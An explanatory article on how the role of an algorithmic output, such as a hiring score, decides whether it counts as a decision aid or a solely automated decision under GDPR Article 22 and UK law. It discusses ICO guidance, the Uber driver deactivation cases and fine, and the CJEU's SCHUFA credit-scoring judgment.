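# Decision aids and automated decisions: how a machine output's role determines its authority over people

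## What it means for a machine's output to advise or to decide

A decision aid is software that produces output about a person, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, for someone else to weigh before deciding that person's case. A solely automated decision is one that an organisation takes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Employers, banks, welfare offices and immigration authorities use software in both ways, and often use the same software for both. Lawmakers have long treated the two differently. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) traces the idea to a French act of 1978 that prohibited automated court decisions, and to the European Commission's position in 1992 that data processing may be "an aid to decision-making" as long as people still exercise judgment. Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation that lets software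 take important decisions must give people specific safeguards, including a way to contest the result. Those safeguards do not apply if the organisation only takes advice from software, though data protection law in general still does.

### Outputs, decisions and the threshold between them

Everyday speech does not distinguish between the output, the recommendation, the decision and its execution. An invented example illustrates the differences. An employer receives 1,000 applications for a post and buys a tool that scores each one from 0 to 100. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The company that built the tool is the provider, and each applicant is an affected person.

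A hiring tool gives an applicant a score of 41. The score is an output, the general name for anything the system produces about a person, but it is not by itself a recommendation. If the tool adds "do not interview", the output becomes a recommendation because it names a course of action. The decision settles which course the employer takes, and execution carries it out, for example by closing the file or sending the email. Software can perform any or all of these steps. Anyone who wants to change the result before it affects the applicant must do so before the decision is executed.

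A threshold turns a score into an outcome. Suppose the employer sets a pass mark of 60, and 300 of 1,000 applicants reach it. If the employer lowers the mark to 55, another 80 go through, although no score has changed. The provider's model produces the scores, but the employer's staff choose the pass mark, which may reflect little more than how many interviews they have time to hold.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), would not count the rejections as human decisions on that basis. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), covers automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK GDPR, Britain's general data protection law. It describes a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. People who design or build a system do not take part in its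 decisions by doing so, because they do that work long before any real case arrives.

The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. A business that accepts only certain payment cards made its decision when it wrote the rule, and the software merely applies it. The ICO's *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, extends this reasoning to "kill questions", the yes-or-no questions employers use to filter out people they cannot hire, such as those without the right to work in the UK. A pass mark of 60 differs from these rules, even though a human also wrote it in advance, because it is applied to an evaluation that the software has made, such as a score of 41, whereas the right to work is a fact that the applicant supplies. The distinction seems less clear for the required "skills" that the ICO also lists among kill questions, since an employer can phrase a judgement about ability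 as a yes-or-no question.

All of this may still change. The ICO opened the guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026 (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November the regulator still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

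### One score in five positions

An output's institutional position is its place in an organisation's procedure, meaning who receives it, when they receive it, and what happens if nobody objects. The hypothetical employer could put the score of 41 in any of five positions without changing the tool's code.

| Position of the score | Who acts | Who can stop the rejection | What the applicant sees |
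|---|---|---|---|
| A note in the file | The recruiter reads all 1,000 applications and decides each one | The recruiter, by deciding otherwise | A decision from the recruiter, probably with no mention of a score |
| A ranking the recruiter may ignore | The recruiter works down a list on which this applicant stands 850th | The recruiter, on opening the application | The same rejection letter that a closely considered candidate receives |
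| A cut-off that hides low scorers | The tool removes 700 applications from view and the recruiter chooses among the other 300 | Whoever can move the cut-off or open the hidden folder | Silence, or a standard rejection once someone has the job |
| A default that stands unless the recruiter writes reasons | The tool marks the application "reject" and the mark becomes final after five days | The recruiter, by writing reasons in time | A rejection in the recruiter's name |
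| An automatic rejection email | The tool scores the application and sends the email | Nobody beforehand; afterwards, staff who agree to reopen the case | An email within minutes, perhaps in the middle of the night |

The note is a standard example of a decision aid. Its operative force, the extent to which it settles the outcome in practice, depends on the recruiter, who has the whole application available. The automatic email is equally easy to classify. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* treats almost exactly this arrangement, a pass mark with a pre-scripted rejection, as a solely automated decision.

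The ranking is harder to classify. The recruiter is formally free to ignore it, but reading all 1,000 applications at four minutes each would take about 67 hours, while reading the top 60 would take four. In the ICO's version, managers interview the highest scorers and manually reject everyone else without considering every application. The ICO also classes this as automated, even though a person issues the rejections. It takes a different view if a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has CVs and other material available, and then decides on each candidate.

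With the default, the recruiter sees every case and can reverse any of them, but only disagreeing with the tool takes extra effort. If reasons take ten minutes to write, reversing all 700 rejections would take about 117 hours, while accepting them would take no extra time. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers don't follow. A low rate could then reflect good recommendations or the effort required to disagree. It could also reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

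Employers can misjudge where they fall on this range. The ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment report describes discussions with 37 employers during 2025. Most thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the regulator concluded that 16 of them probably were. This result can't be generalized to all employers, because the ICO had picked companies that looked likely to use such tools. *Recruitment rewired*, the report's summary, also stresses that the employers took part voluntarily and that this was not an audit.

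A tool meant to aid decisions can end up making some of them. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, though a successful candidate in the same round may have received a properly human decision. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had already noted that a process can automate decisions for only some of the people in it. Whether a tool is a decision aid therefore depends on how the organisation handled each case, and a provider cannot guarantee it by labelling the product that way.

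Applicants cannot easily find out whether a machine's output advised on their application or decided it. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells them that they can ask how an automated decision was reached, give their point of view and request that a person look again. But the ICO found that employers who believed they were not automating any decisions had not put these safeguards in place, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision.

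### Involvement that produces a decision and involvement that corrects one

The five positions differ in what happens if the recruiter does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use this difference to distinguish two general kinds of human involvement. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it. They compare a person in this role to a gate, and reserve the phrase "human in the loop" for such cases. Involvement is corrective if the process produces a decision by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override it. They compare this person to a switch, and use the phrase "human on the loop".

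The test is what happens while the recruiter is on holiday. If the score is a note in the file, or a ranking, nobody is rejected until the recruiter returns, which makes the recruiter a gate. Under the default, 700 rejections become final during the holiday, so the recruiter is a switch. With the automatic email, the recruiter can be neither before it goes out. The hidden cut-off has no single answer, because the recruiter is a gate for the 300 visible applications but plays no part in removing the other 700. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on which process one has in mind, and give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its route alone.

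Older scales of automation treat the shift from advising to deciding as a difference of degree. On one well-known scale from 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion at level five if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six.

Baum and Laux also separate corrective roles by timing. A recruiter who can cancel a rejection before it goes out acts synchronously. A manager who reads the logs each month and adjusts the pass mark acts asynchronously, which may help later applicants but not the one who scored 41. Someone who sets the system's limits in advance and revises them based on its performance has an anticipatory role. A review that the applicant requests after the rejection doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles, because it concerns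 one person's outcome, as a cancellation does, but comes after that outcome has taken effect.

If the employer's procedure requires a signature on every rejection, the person who signs has a constitutive role, even if they sign without thinking. Baum and Laux say this explicitly, and argue that a well-prepared person in a corrective role may protect people better than one who merely signs off on each decision. Their argument is conceptual, and they present no experiment of their own to support it, but it shows why a requirement that a human be present somewhere in the chain can be met with so little effort.

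They add a second distinction, about how the person thinks. A judge who weighs a reoffending score beside the case file and their own legal reasoning keeps a separate judgement. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not form the same judgement without the machine. The test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same view independently. Nearly every recruiter could have, so the test does little to establish whether a particular recruiter did.

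### What "automated" covers

Organisations also use outputs for different purposes. In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (*German Law Journal*, 2024), Palmiotto draws on Derya Ozkul's survey of European practice to sort the systems that authorities use in migration and asylum cases into four groups.

The first group is solely automated decisions, which in this field mostly favour the applicant. Norway's immigration directorate grants some family residence and citizenship applications automatically and sends the rest to caseworkers.

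In automated triage, the output determines which path a case takes. After Brexit, the UK used such a system to distribute applications from European residents, sending more complex cases to more senior staff. The European Commission regards tools of this type as low risk because officials can redirect a misrouted file. Palmiotto replies with the example of hospital triage, where a patient who needs urgent care but receives a green label instead of a red one may suffer badly, whoever makes the later decisions. The UK's "visa streaming" tool supports her point. From 2015 to 2020 it sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, using nationality as one factor, and officers examined the higher-risk applicants more closely. The Home Office defended it as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but applicants of certain nationalities faced longer waits and more refusals. The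 Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the challenge to it.

Some automated tools flag people for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used one that rates couples red or green for the risk of a sham marriage. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews, visits to the couple's home and a delay of up to 70 days. Officials formally choose each of these steps, but they do so in response to the rating.

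Automated evidence is an output that someone uses to prove a fact. In Palmiotto's main example, Canadian authorities revoked the refugee status of two sisters from Somalia, relying primarily on a facial recognition comparison that appeared to show they were Kenyan. A court later found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair. In Germany, a dialect tool produces estimates such as "60% Arabic Levantine", which go into an asylum seeker's file.

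A single output can belong to several groups. A caseworker who considers a later application for permanent residence can still see the sham-marriage rating and use it as evidence. The job score is triage when it sets the order in which the recruiter reads applications, but it becomes evidence if the recruiter takes a score of 41 as proof that the applicant lacks a skill. Palmiotto argues that the labels are useful in practice because each one points to existing law. Suspicion has to be reasonable and specific to the individual, and people can demand to see and answer the evidence against them, whether or not a machine produced it. The taxonomy comes from one area of government, and she invites specialists in other areas to extend it.

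### Significant effect

Most automated outputs never attract special duties, because little depends on them. The duties usually apply when an output significantly affects a person, either by changing their legal position or by having an effect of similar weight on, for example, their income, work, credit, housing or health. Refusing a visa, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine all have legal effects. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without meaningful human involvement as examples of effects of similar weight. A video service also chooses what to recommend next without any human involvement, but the consequences are normally too slight to count. Palmiotto summarises European guidance as covering effects on people's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long those effects last and, at the extreme, exclusion or discrimination.

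The same type of decision can affect people very differently. A frozen bank account is an inconvenience for someone with savings elsewhere and may be a crisis for someone whose rent is due. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently tell the two groups apart to apply the safeguards to everyone. Favourable outcomes can count too. Binns and Veale, whom Palmiotto follows here, point out that the EU's data protection rules for police refer to "adverse" legal effects, while the GDPR omits the word.

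### The question that divides the four views

People who agree that a lost job opportunity is significant can still disagree about what should trigger the employer's duties to the applicant who scored 41. The trigger could be who formally decides, how much the output influences the result, how the applicant can contest it, or the stakes alone.

People disagree about the default that stands unless the recruiter writes reasons. Those who hold that a person must take the decision would ask whether a recruiter who let five days pass has decided anything. Those who look to influence would ask how often recruiters depart from the mark, and why. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, leans toward this second view in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which proposes that deployers presume automation whenever staff rely heavily on a system's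 recommendations. A third group would accept the default, and even the automatic email, provided that the applicant learns about the score and can get a person to reconsider it. On the last view, the recruiter's role does not reduce the employer's duties at all. The employer would owe the same impact assessment, a documented examination of the tool's likely effects on people, in all five positions, because the applicant stands to lose the same job in each.

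## The view that a person must take the decision

The oldest legal answer is that a person must take any decision that seriously affects someone else. Software may inform that person, as a score of 41 informs a recruiter who has read the application, but it may not replace them unless the organisation has a special justification. This is the EU's legal position under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The reasons for requiring a person

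The simplest argument is that, as a matter of respect, someone who stands to lose something important has a claim to another person's attention. If an automatic pass mark rejects a job applicant, nobody has considered whether that applicant should get the job. Supporters of a human decision can object to this even where the tool judges applications as well as a recruiter would. Because the argument doesn't depend on error rates, most empirical criticism doesn't affect it, but it is also hard to weigh against the benefits of automation. Some applicants would presumably prefer a fast and consistent tool to a tired recruiter, and the ICO's *What is ADM?*, part of its 2026 draft guidance, lists speed and consistency among those benefits.

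A human decision also leaves someone answerable for it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes this as the purpose of the European rule. The company is legally responsible whether a recruiter or a tool rejects the applicant, so the argument must concern more than liability. A recruiter must find the reasons good enough before acting on them, and can later defend them to the applicant or a court. If the company automates the rejection, it can explain how the tool works, but nobody there has judged this applicant unsuitable.

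People can also notice facts that a model lacks. The ICO warns that what holds for a large part of the population may not hold for an individual. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that then advised on EU data protection law, describes a hypothetical credit card company in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The company cuts a customer's limit after analysing other customers who live in the same area and use the same shops. An employee could check the customer's own repayment record, which might be perfect. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) describes a real example from Austria, where the public employment service used an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' prospects. The service's guidelines told counsellors to consider motivation, addiction, debt and housing, none of which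 the algorithm could take into account. This argument depends more on the quality of the review than the other arguments for a human decision do, because a counsellor who never asks about matters such as debt adds nothing to the algorithm's estimate.

The last argument is practical. An employer can tell from its procedure, before any applications arrive, whether a person will decide each case. If its duties depended on how strongly the tool influenced recruiters, the employer might need months of data on their decisions to know what it had to do. The rule also protects applicants who never learn about the software, since the employer has to comply whether or not anyone complains.

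### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

France adopted its data protection act on 6 January 1978. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, the act prohibited automated decisions by courts, public authorities and private bodies where the decision involved assessing human behaviour and the processing would define someone's profile or personality. It also gave people a right to know and challenge the reasoning used in the automated processing.

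Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive, adopted in October 1995, required a similar rule in every member state. It covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person. One French criminal case used a computerised comparison of a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues. In 1998 the Cour de cassation held that the rule did not cover this comparison because it did not define anyone's profile or personality.

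Countries also disagreed about what kind of rule Article 15 was. Belgium treated it as a ban, while Sweden let individuals opt out of automated decisions. Regulators and courts rarely applied it. One exception was a case about French university admissions. An algorithm ranked applicants by place of residence, order of preferences and family situation, and another made offers from the ranking. If tied applicants outnumbered the places, the software chose among them at random. University staff could not influence any offer. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found a breach and ordered the universities to introduce meaningful human intervention.

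The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the core of the old rule but applies even when the software does not evaluate the person. The Working Party's example is speeding fines issued purely on camera evidence, which are automated decisions even though nobody has profiled the driver. The GDPR also added explicit consent to the grounds on which an organisation may automate a decision.

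Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" such decisions, and this wording revived the old disagreement over whether it is a prohibition or a right that individuals must invoke. If individuals must invoke it, an employer may automate rejections until an applicant objects, whereas under a prohibition the employer needs a valid exception from the start. The Working Party chose the prohibition, reasoning that the GDPR describes when automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies they are otherwise forbidden. Regulators now enforce Article 22 on that basis. The practical argument for a human decision depends on this reading, because a right to object would be of little use to applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

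### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe it as a resolution about a particular person, formal enough to stand apart from the steps that prepare or support it. On that description, the score of 41 is preparation and the rejection is the decision. The EU's Court of Justice later took a broader view in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, goes further in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's law on online platforms. It accepts that a platform's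 choice of what content to show someone may count as a decision, notably if the consequences for that person can be serious.

The word "solely" has caused the most litigation. Read literally, it would exclude from the rule any process in which a person handles the file at all. Regulators instead ask whether a person was meaningfully involved.

The Working Party's examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. Effects of similar weight are harder to identify, and the same kind of output may have such an effect in one case but not in another. An advertisement for a fashion shop normally has no significant effect, but repeated advertisements for high-interest loans may have one on somebody already in financial difficulty. Italy's data protection authority found that the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo significantly affected riders by ranking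 them, because the ranking opened or closed opportunities to earn. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people as possible fraudsters. It found that a risk report significantly affected the person's private life even though the report had no legal effect. The court struck the scheme down on human rights grounds and left open whether Article 22 applied.

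### Exceptions, safeguards and sensitive data

An organisation may still automate a significant decision on three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The Working Party says that automation is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same goal by an effective method that intrudes less on privacy. But it accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 applications, which one recruiter could read in about 67 hours, would have a weaker case for using it. A law may also authorise automation for purposes such as detecting fraud and tax evasion, but it must contain its own safeguards.

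Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees the affected person at least human intervention, a chance to give their side, and a way to challenge the decision. The Working Party expects the reviewer to examine all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. The recitals, which guide the GDPR's interpretation, also list an explanation of the decision as a safeguard.

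Human involvement before a decision can therefore take the case outside Article 22, while human involvement afterwards is a remedy under it. An employer cannot avoid the article by offering human review only after the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers higher credit limits, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO classes these decisions as solely automated.

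Article 22(4) sets a tighter limit for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. One of the three exceptions must apply, and the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Protection for children is less definite, because a recital says that decisions covered by Article 22 should not concern a child, but the article does not. The Working Party concluded that there is no absolute ban, but advised organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions for children.

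### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Working Party begins its test by warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. In its comments on the draft, the campaign group Privacy International (2017) supported this rule but asked for clearer guidance on how to tell a solely automated decision from a human decision based on a profile.

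The ICO's draft of March 2026 is more detailed. It interprets UK legislation that now uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" itself.

| | Article 29 Working Party | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Has the authority and competence to change the decision | Has the discretion and authority to change it, and the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
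| What the reviewer considers | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision |
| Timing | Before the organisation delivers the decision | Before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it |
| Extent | More than a token gesture | Every decision about a person; occasional spot checks are not enough |
| Records | The degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment | How the person was involved in the decision |

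Both tests combine the reviewer's position with the reviewer's conduct. An organisation can establish the position in advance through job descriptions, training and access to files. Conduct is harder to guarantee because it depends on how the reviewer handles each case. This weakens the claim that organisations can apply the rule in advance. An employer can design a process that should qualify, but it cannot know whether a decision qualifies until its staff have made it.

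Under the ICO's position on spot checks, a manager who carefully rereads 50 of the 700 applications that a tool rejects may learn a good deal about the tool, but the other 650 applicants have still received solely automated decisions.

An organisation that fails the test in the EU needs one of the three exceptions. In the UK, where Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026, it may generally automate significant decisions if it provides safeguards, though the restrictions are tighter for sensitive data. The UK guidance was apparently still a draft in early December 2026, and the ICO is preparing a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

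Earlier rulings show that the instructions given to reviewers can matter a great deal. Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted that the employment service's counsellors took their own decisions, partly because the service had trained them to treat the algorithm's result as one source among several. The Portuguese data protection authority doubted a university's similar claim about software that scored students for suspected cheating in online exams. Professors would have made the final decision, but the university had given them no criteria for interpreting the scores. The authority thought the professors might validate the system's results "as a rule".

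Other cases required less human involvement. Applicants for a gun licence in the Netherlands take a computerised psychological test. A police chief makes the decision, also considering a background check and the applicant's statements. But if the applicant fails the test, the police chief refuses the licence unless there are clear reasons to doubt the result. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna count this among the cases where human involvement kept the process outside Article 22, although it closely resembles a default that stands unless somebody writes reasons.

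### Uber's reviewers in court

Courts in Amsterdam, where the ride-hailing company Uber has its European headquarters, have disagreed on whether people or software deactivated Uber's drivers.

On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in a case involving four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software only detected possible fraud. It said that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two team members had to agree before the company deactivated an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam district court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, the court relied on this explanation in finding "meaningful human intervention".

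Uber's software had also automatically blocked drivers' accounts after a fraud signal, until the driver contacted the company. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that the court did not regard this as the kind of lasting effect that Article 22 requires. In a judgment on Ola, a competing service, the same court found that automatic fines and fare deductions significantly affected drivers. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was also the first time a Dutch court required a company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision.

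Uber had already lost a separate case because it did not appear in court. Six drivers had asked the District Court to reverse their deactivations. The court gave judgment by default on 24 February 2021 and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week or pay €5,000 for each day of delay, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*. When the judgment became public in April, Uber said that it had not known about the case and called the ruling "automatic and not considered", as the IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports. The drivers' lawyer told Computer Weekly that bailiffs had served the papers at Uber's headquarters (*Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*). The judgment is little help in deciding what counts as human involvement, because nobody presented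 evidence for Uber.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviews more closely on 4 April 2023. Uber again said that members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) and *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, put the finding more strongly, describing the reviews as merely symbolic. The difference matters for other companies because, in WageIndicator's account, the court did not have to establish what happened in Kraków. It expected Uber to prove that the review was real, and Uber failed to.

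The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had led to their dismissal and how much weight each factor carried in general. It would not let Uber withhold this information as a trade secret. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

### The fine of August 2026

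The largest penalty under Article 22 came from a regulator, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints by 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took to the CNIL. The AP led the investigation because of where Uber is headquartered, and the CNIL cooperated. The decision covers incidents from 2018 to 2022.

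The AP found that Uber had broken the prohibition on automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud. They also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

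Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, says that Uber denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. The company also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. This is hard to reconcile with the denial, although the wording may be a journalist's paraphrase.

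Uber reportedly answered that its temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. This implies that they did not affect drivers significantly, and the District Court accepted a similar argument in 2021. The AP considered the effect significant because a suspended driver immediately loses all income from the platform. Uber has appealed, so a court may have to decide between these views, but there is no final ruling. According to the AP, Uber has stopped the practices at issue.

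The fine shows that regulators will enforce Article 22 with large penalties, but it gives little guidance on how much human review is enough. The AP found no human involvement in the decisions it penalised, so it did not need to assess the quality of any review. The 2023 judgment is the more useful precedent for an employer with human reviewers.

### The problem of the nominal reviewer

The main objection to this view is that a company can escape the rule by adding a person who does very little. An employee who spent five seconds on each of 700 automatic rejections would finish in under an hour, while reading the same applications at four minutes each would take about 47 hours. If both count as human decisions, the employer has an incentive to choose the quicker review, and applicants lose the right to contest an automated decision without anyone properly considering their applications. Défenseur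 des droits (2025), the French public body that handles complaints about rights and discrimination, points to similar doubts about how much people contribute to administrative decisions that authorities describe as only "partially automated".

The reply is that the five-second review would fail the "meaningful" test under both the Working Party's guidelines and the ICO's draft, because the employee has not considered the relevant data. The AP has taken the same approach. According to PPC Land, it proposed in a 2025 consultation that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case warrants it.

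This answers the objection in principle, but outsiders still have to find out what reviewers do. The company holds the evidence, and the two main Uber judgments show that the outcome depends heavily on who must produce it. In 2021 the court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, but in 2023 the appeal court wanted proof of how the procedure worked, and the same kind of review failed. The test seems reasonably strong where courts follow the 2023 approach and companies must keep records of individual reviews, but it is much weaker where a written policy is enough. Most applicants are also less able to bring a case than Uber's drivers, who were supported by unions and campaign groups.

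A reviewer can also meet every legal criterion and still agree with the software almost every time. The criteria alone are not enough to tell whether the reviewer agrees because the recommendations are good or because of automation bias.

A company can gain less than the objection implies, because the rest of the GDPR still applies. Spain's data protection authority decided in January 2021 that CaixaBank's employees, not its software, took the decisions that followed from customer profiling. It still fined the bank €6 million for failing to properly inform customers or obtain valid consent. But the customers could not claim Article 22's specific protection, including the right to have a person reconsider the result.

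On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in hiring as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, the sixth annual joint project by national authorities. Participation is voluntary, and the EDPB expected authorities to sign up in the weeks after its announcement. They will look at tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI, and focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and candidates' related right of access to information. An applicant who can learn how an employer used the score of 41 has some chance of showing that nobody reviewed it.

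## The view that influence on the outcome is what counts

On the second main view, an output is a decision if the outcome regularly follows from it, no matter who signs it. Suppose an employer rejects almost everyone who scores below 60. Even if a recruiter opens every file and signs every letter, supporters of this view would say the employer decides by score. They would look for a pattern across many cases, while people who insist on a human decision would ask what the recruiter did with each application. Both groups would usually object to a five-second review, but they can disagree about a recruiter who reads every application carefully and still agrees with the tool 98% of the time.

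If the outcome follows from a score, this view can also place duties on the separate company that produced the score, even towards a person it has never dealt with. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) accepted this in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (*Case C‑634/21*).

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other businesses information about people's creditworthiness. It has files on more than 68 million people, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026). A SCHUFA score is an estimated probability that someone will do something in the future, such as repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have.

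A lender refused a loan to a person identified in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. It would not disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the contract decisions.

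OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that producing SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision under Article 22. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. On the requirement of a significant effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

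Genicot finds it curious that the CJEU considered the lender's reliance on the score under the heading of effects, since reliance seems to bear on whether the score is a decision. Reliance and effect are different, because a shop might follow a score every time it chooses which customers receive a free pen without the score significantly affecting anyone. The choice of heading made no difference in OQ's case, because refusing a loan is significant on any reading.

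The CJEU also argued that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a "lacuna in legal protection" and create a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22. The agency, SCHUFA, would not have to give the consumer, OQ, the information that the GDPR requires about the logic of an automated decision. The bank might have to give it, but generally would not have it.

This argument is convincing about information, because only SCHUFA knows how it calculates the score. It is weaker for the other safeguards, because a SCHUFA employee who reconsiders a case can correct the data and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan. Lawmakers could also have closed the information gap by making agencies explain every score, without calling any score a decision.

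### What the score's producer has to do

The judgment confirmed the regulators' reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. SCHUFA would therefore need one of the article's three exceptions to produce scores that lenders rely on heavily. It would also have to tell people about the automated decision and offer the usual safeguards. A lender's own refusal may be a second automated decision, in which case Article 22 would apply to the lender too.

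Section 31 of the federal data protection act was the only German law that might have authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, because the section regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left the question to that court, but warned that without a valid law SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

In hiring, the same reasoning could apply to the provider that gave an applicant a score of 41. The provider resembles SCHUFA if it calculates the scores and sends them to an employer that rejects nearly everyone below 60. The comparison is weaker if the employer runs the software itself, because the employer then controls both the scoring and the rejection and cannot shift responsibility to another company.

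### Who has to prove reliance

The CJEU did not presume that banks generally follow SCHUFA's scores. As PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out, it left national courts to examine this case by case, and they have done so in different ways.

In LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a regional court ordered a credit agency to explain the scores it had sent to several lenders and to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. A higher regional court was much less receptive in a preliminary order of January 2026. According to the published summary of OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), Article 22 applies only if the automated decision takes direct legal effect without a third party independently intervening, so producing or passing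 on a score is not enough. This fits the SCHUFA judgment if "independently" means that the bank actually decides for itself, but not if formal responsibility for the decision is sufficient, because OQ's lender had that too. In VwGH (2026), a June ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court kept closer to the CJEU and asked whether the rating played a determining role in the third party's decision.

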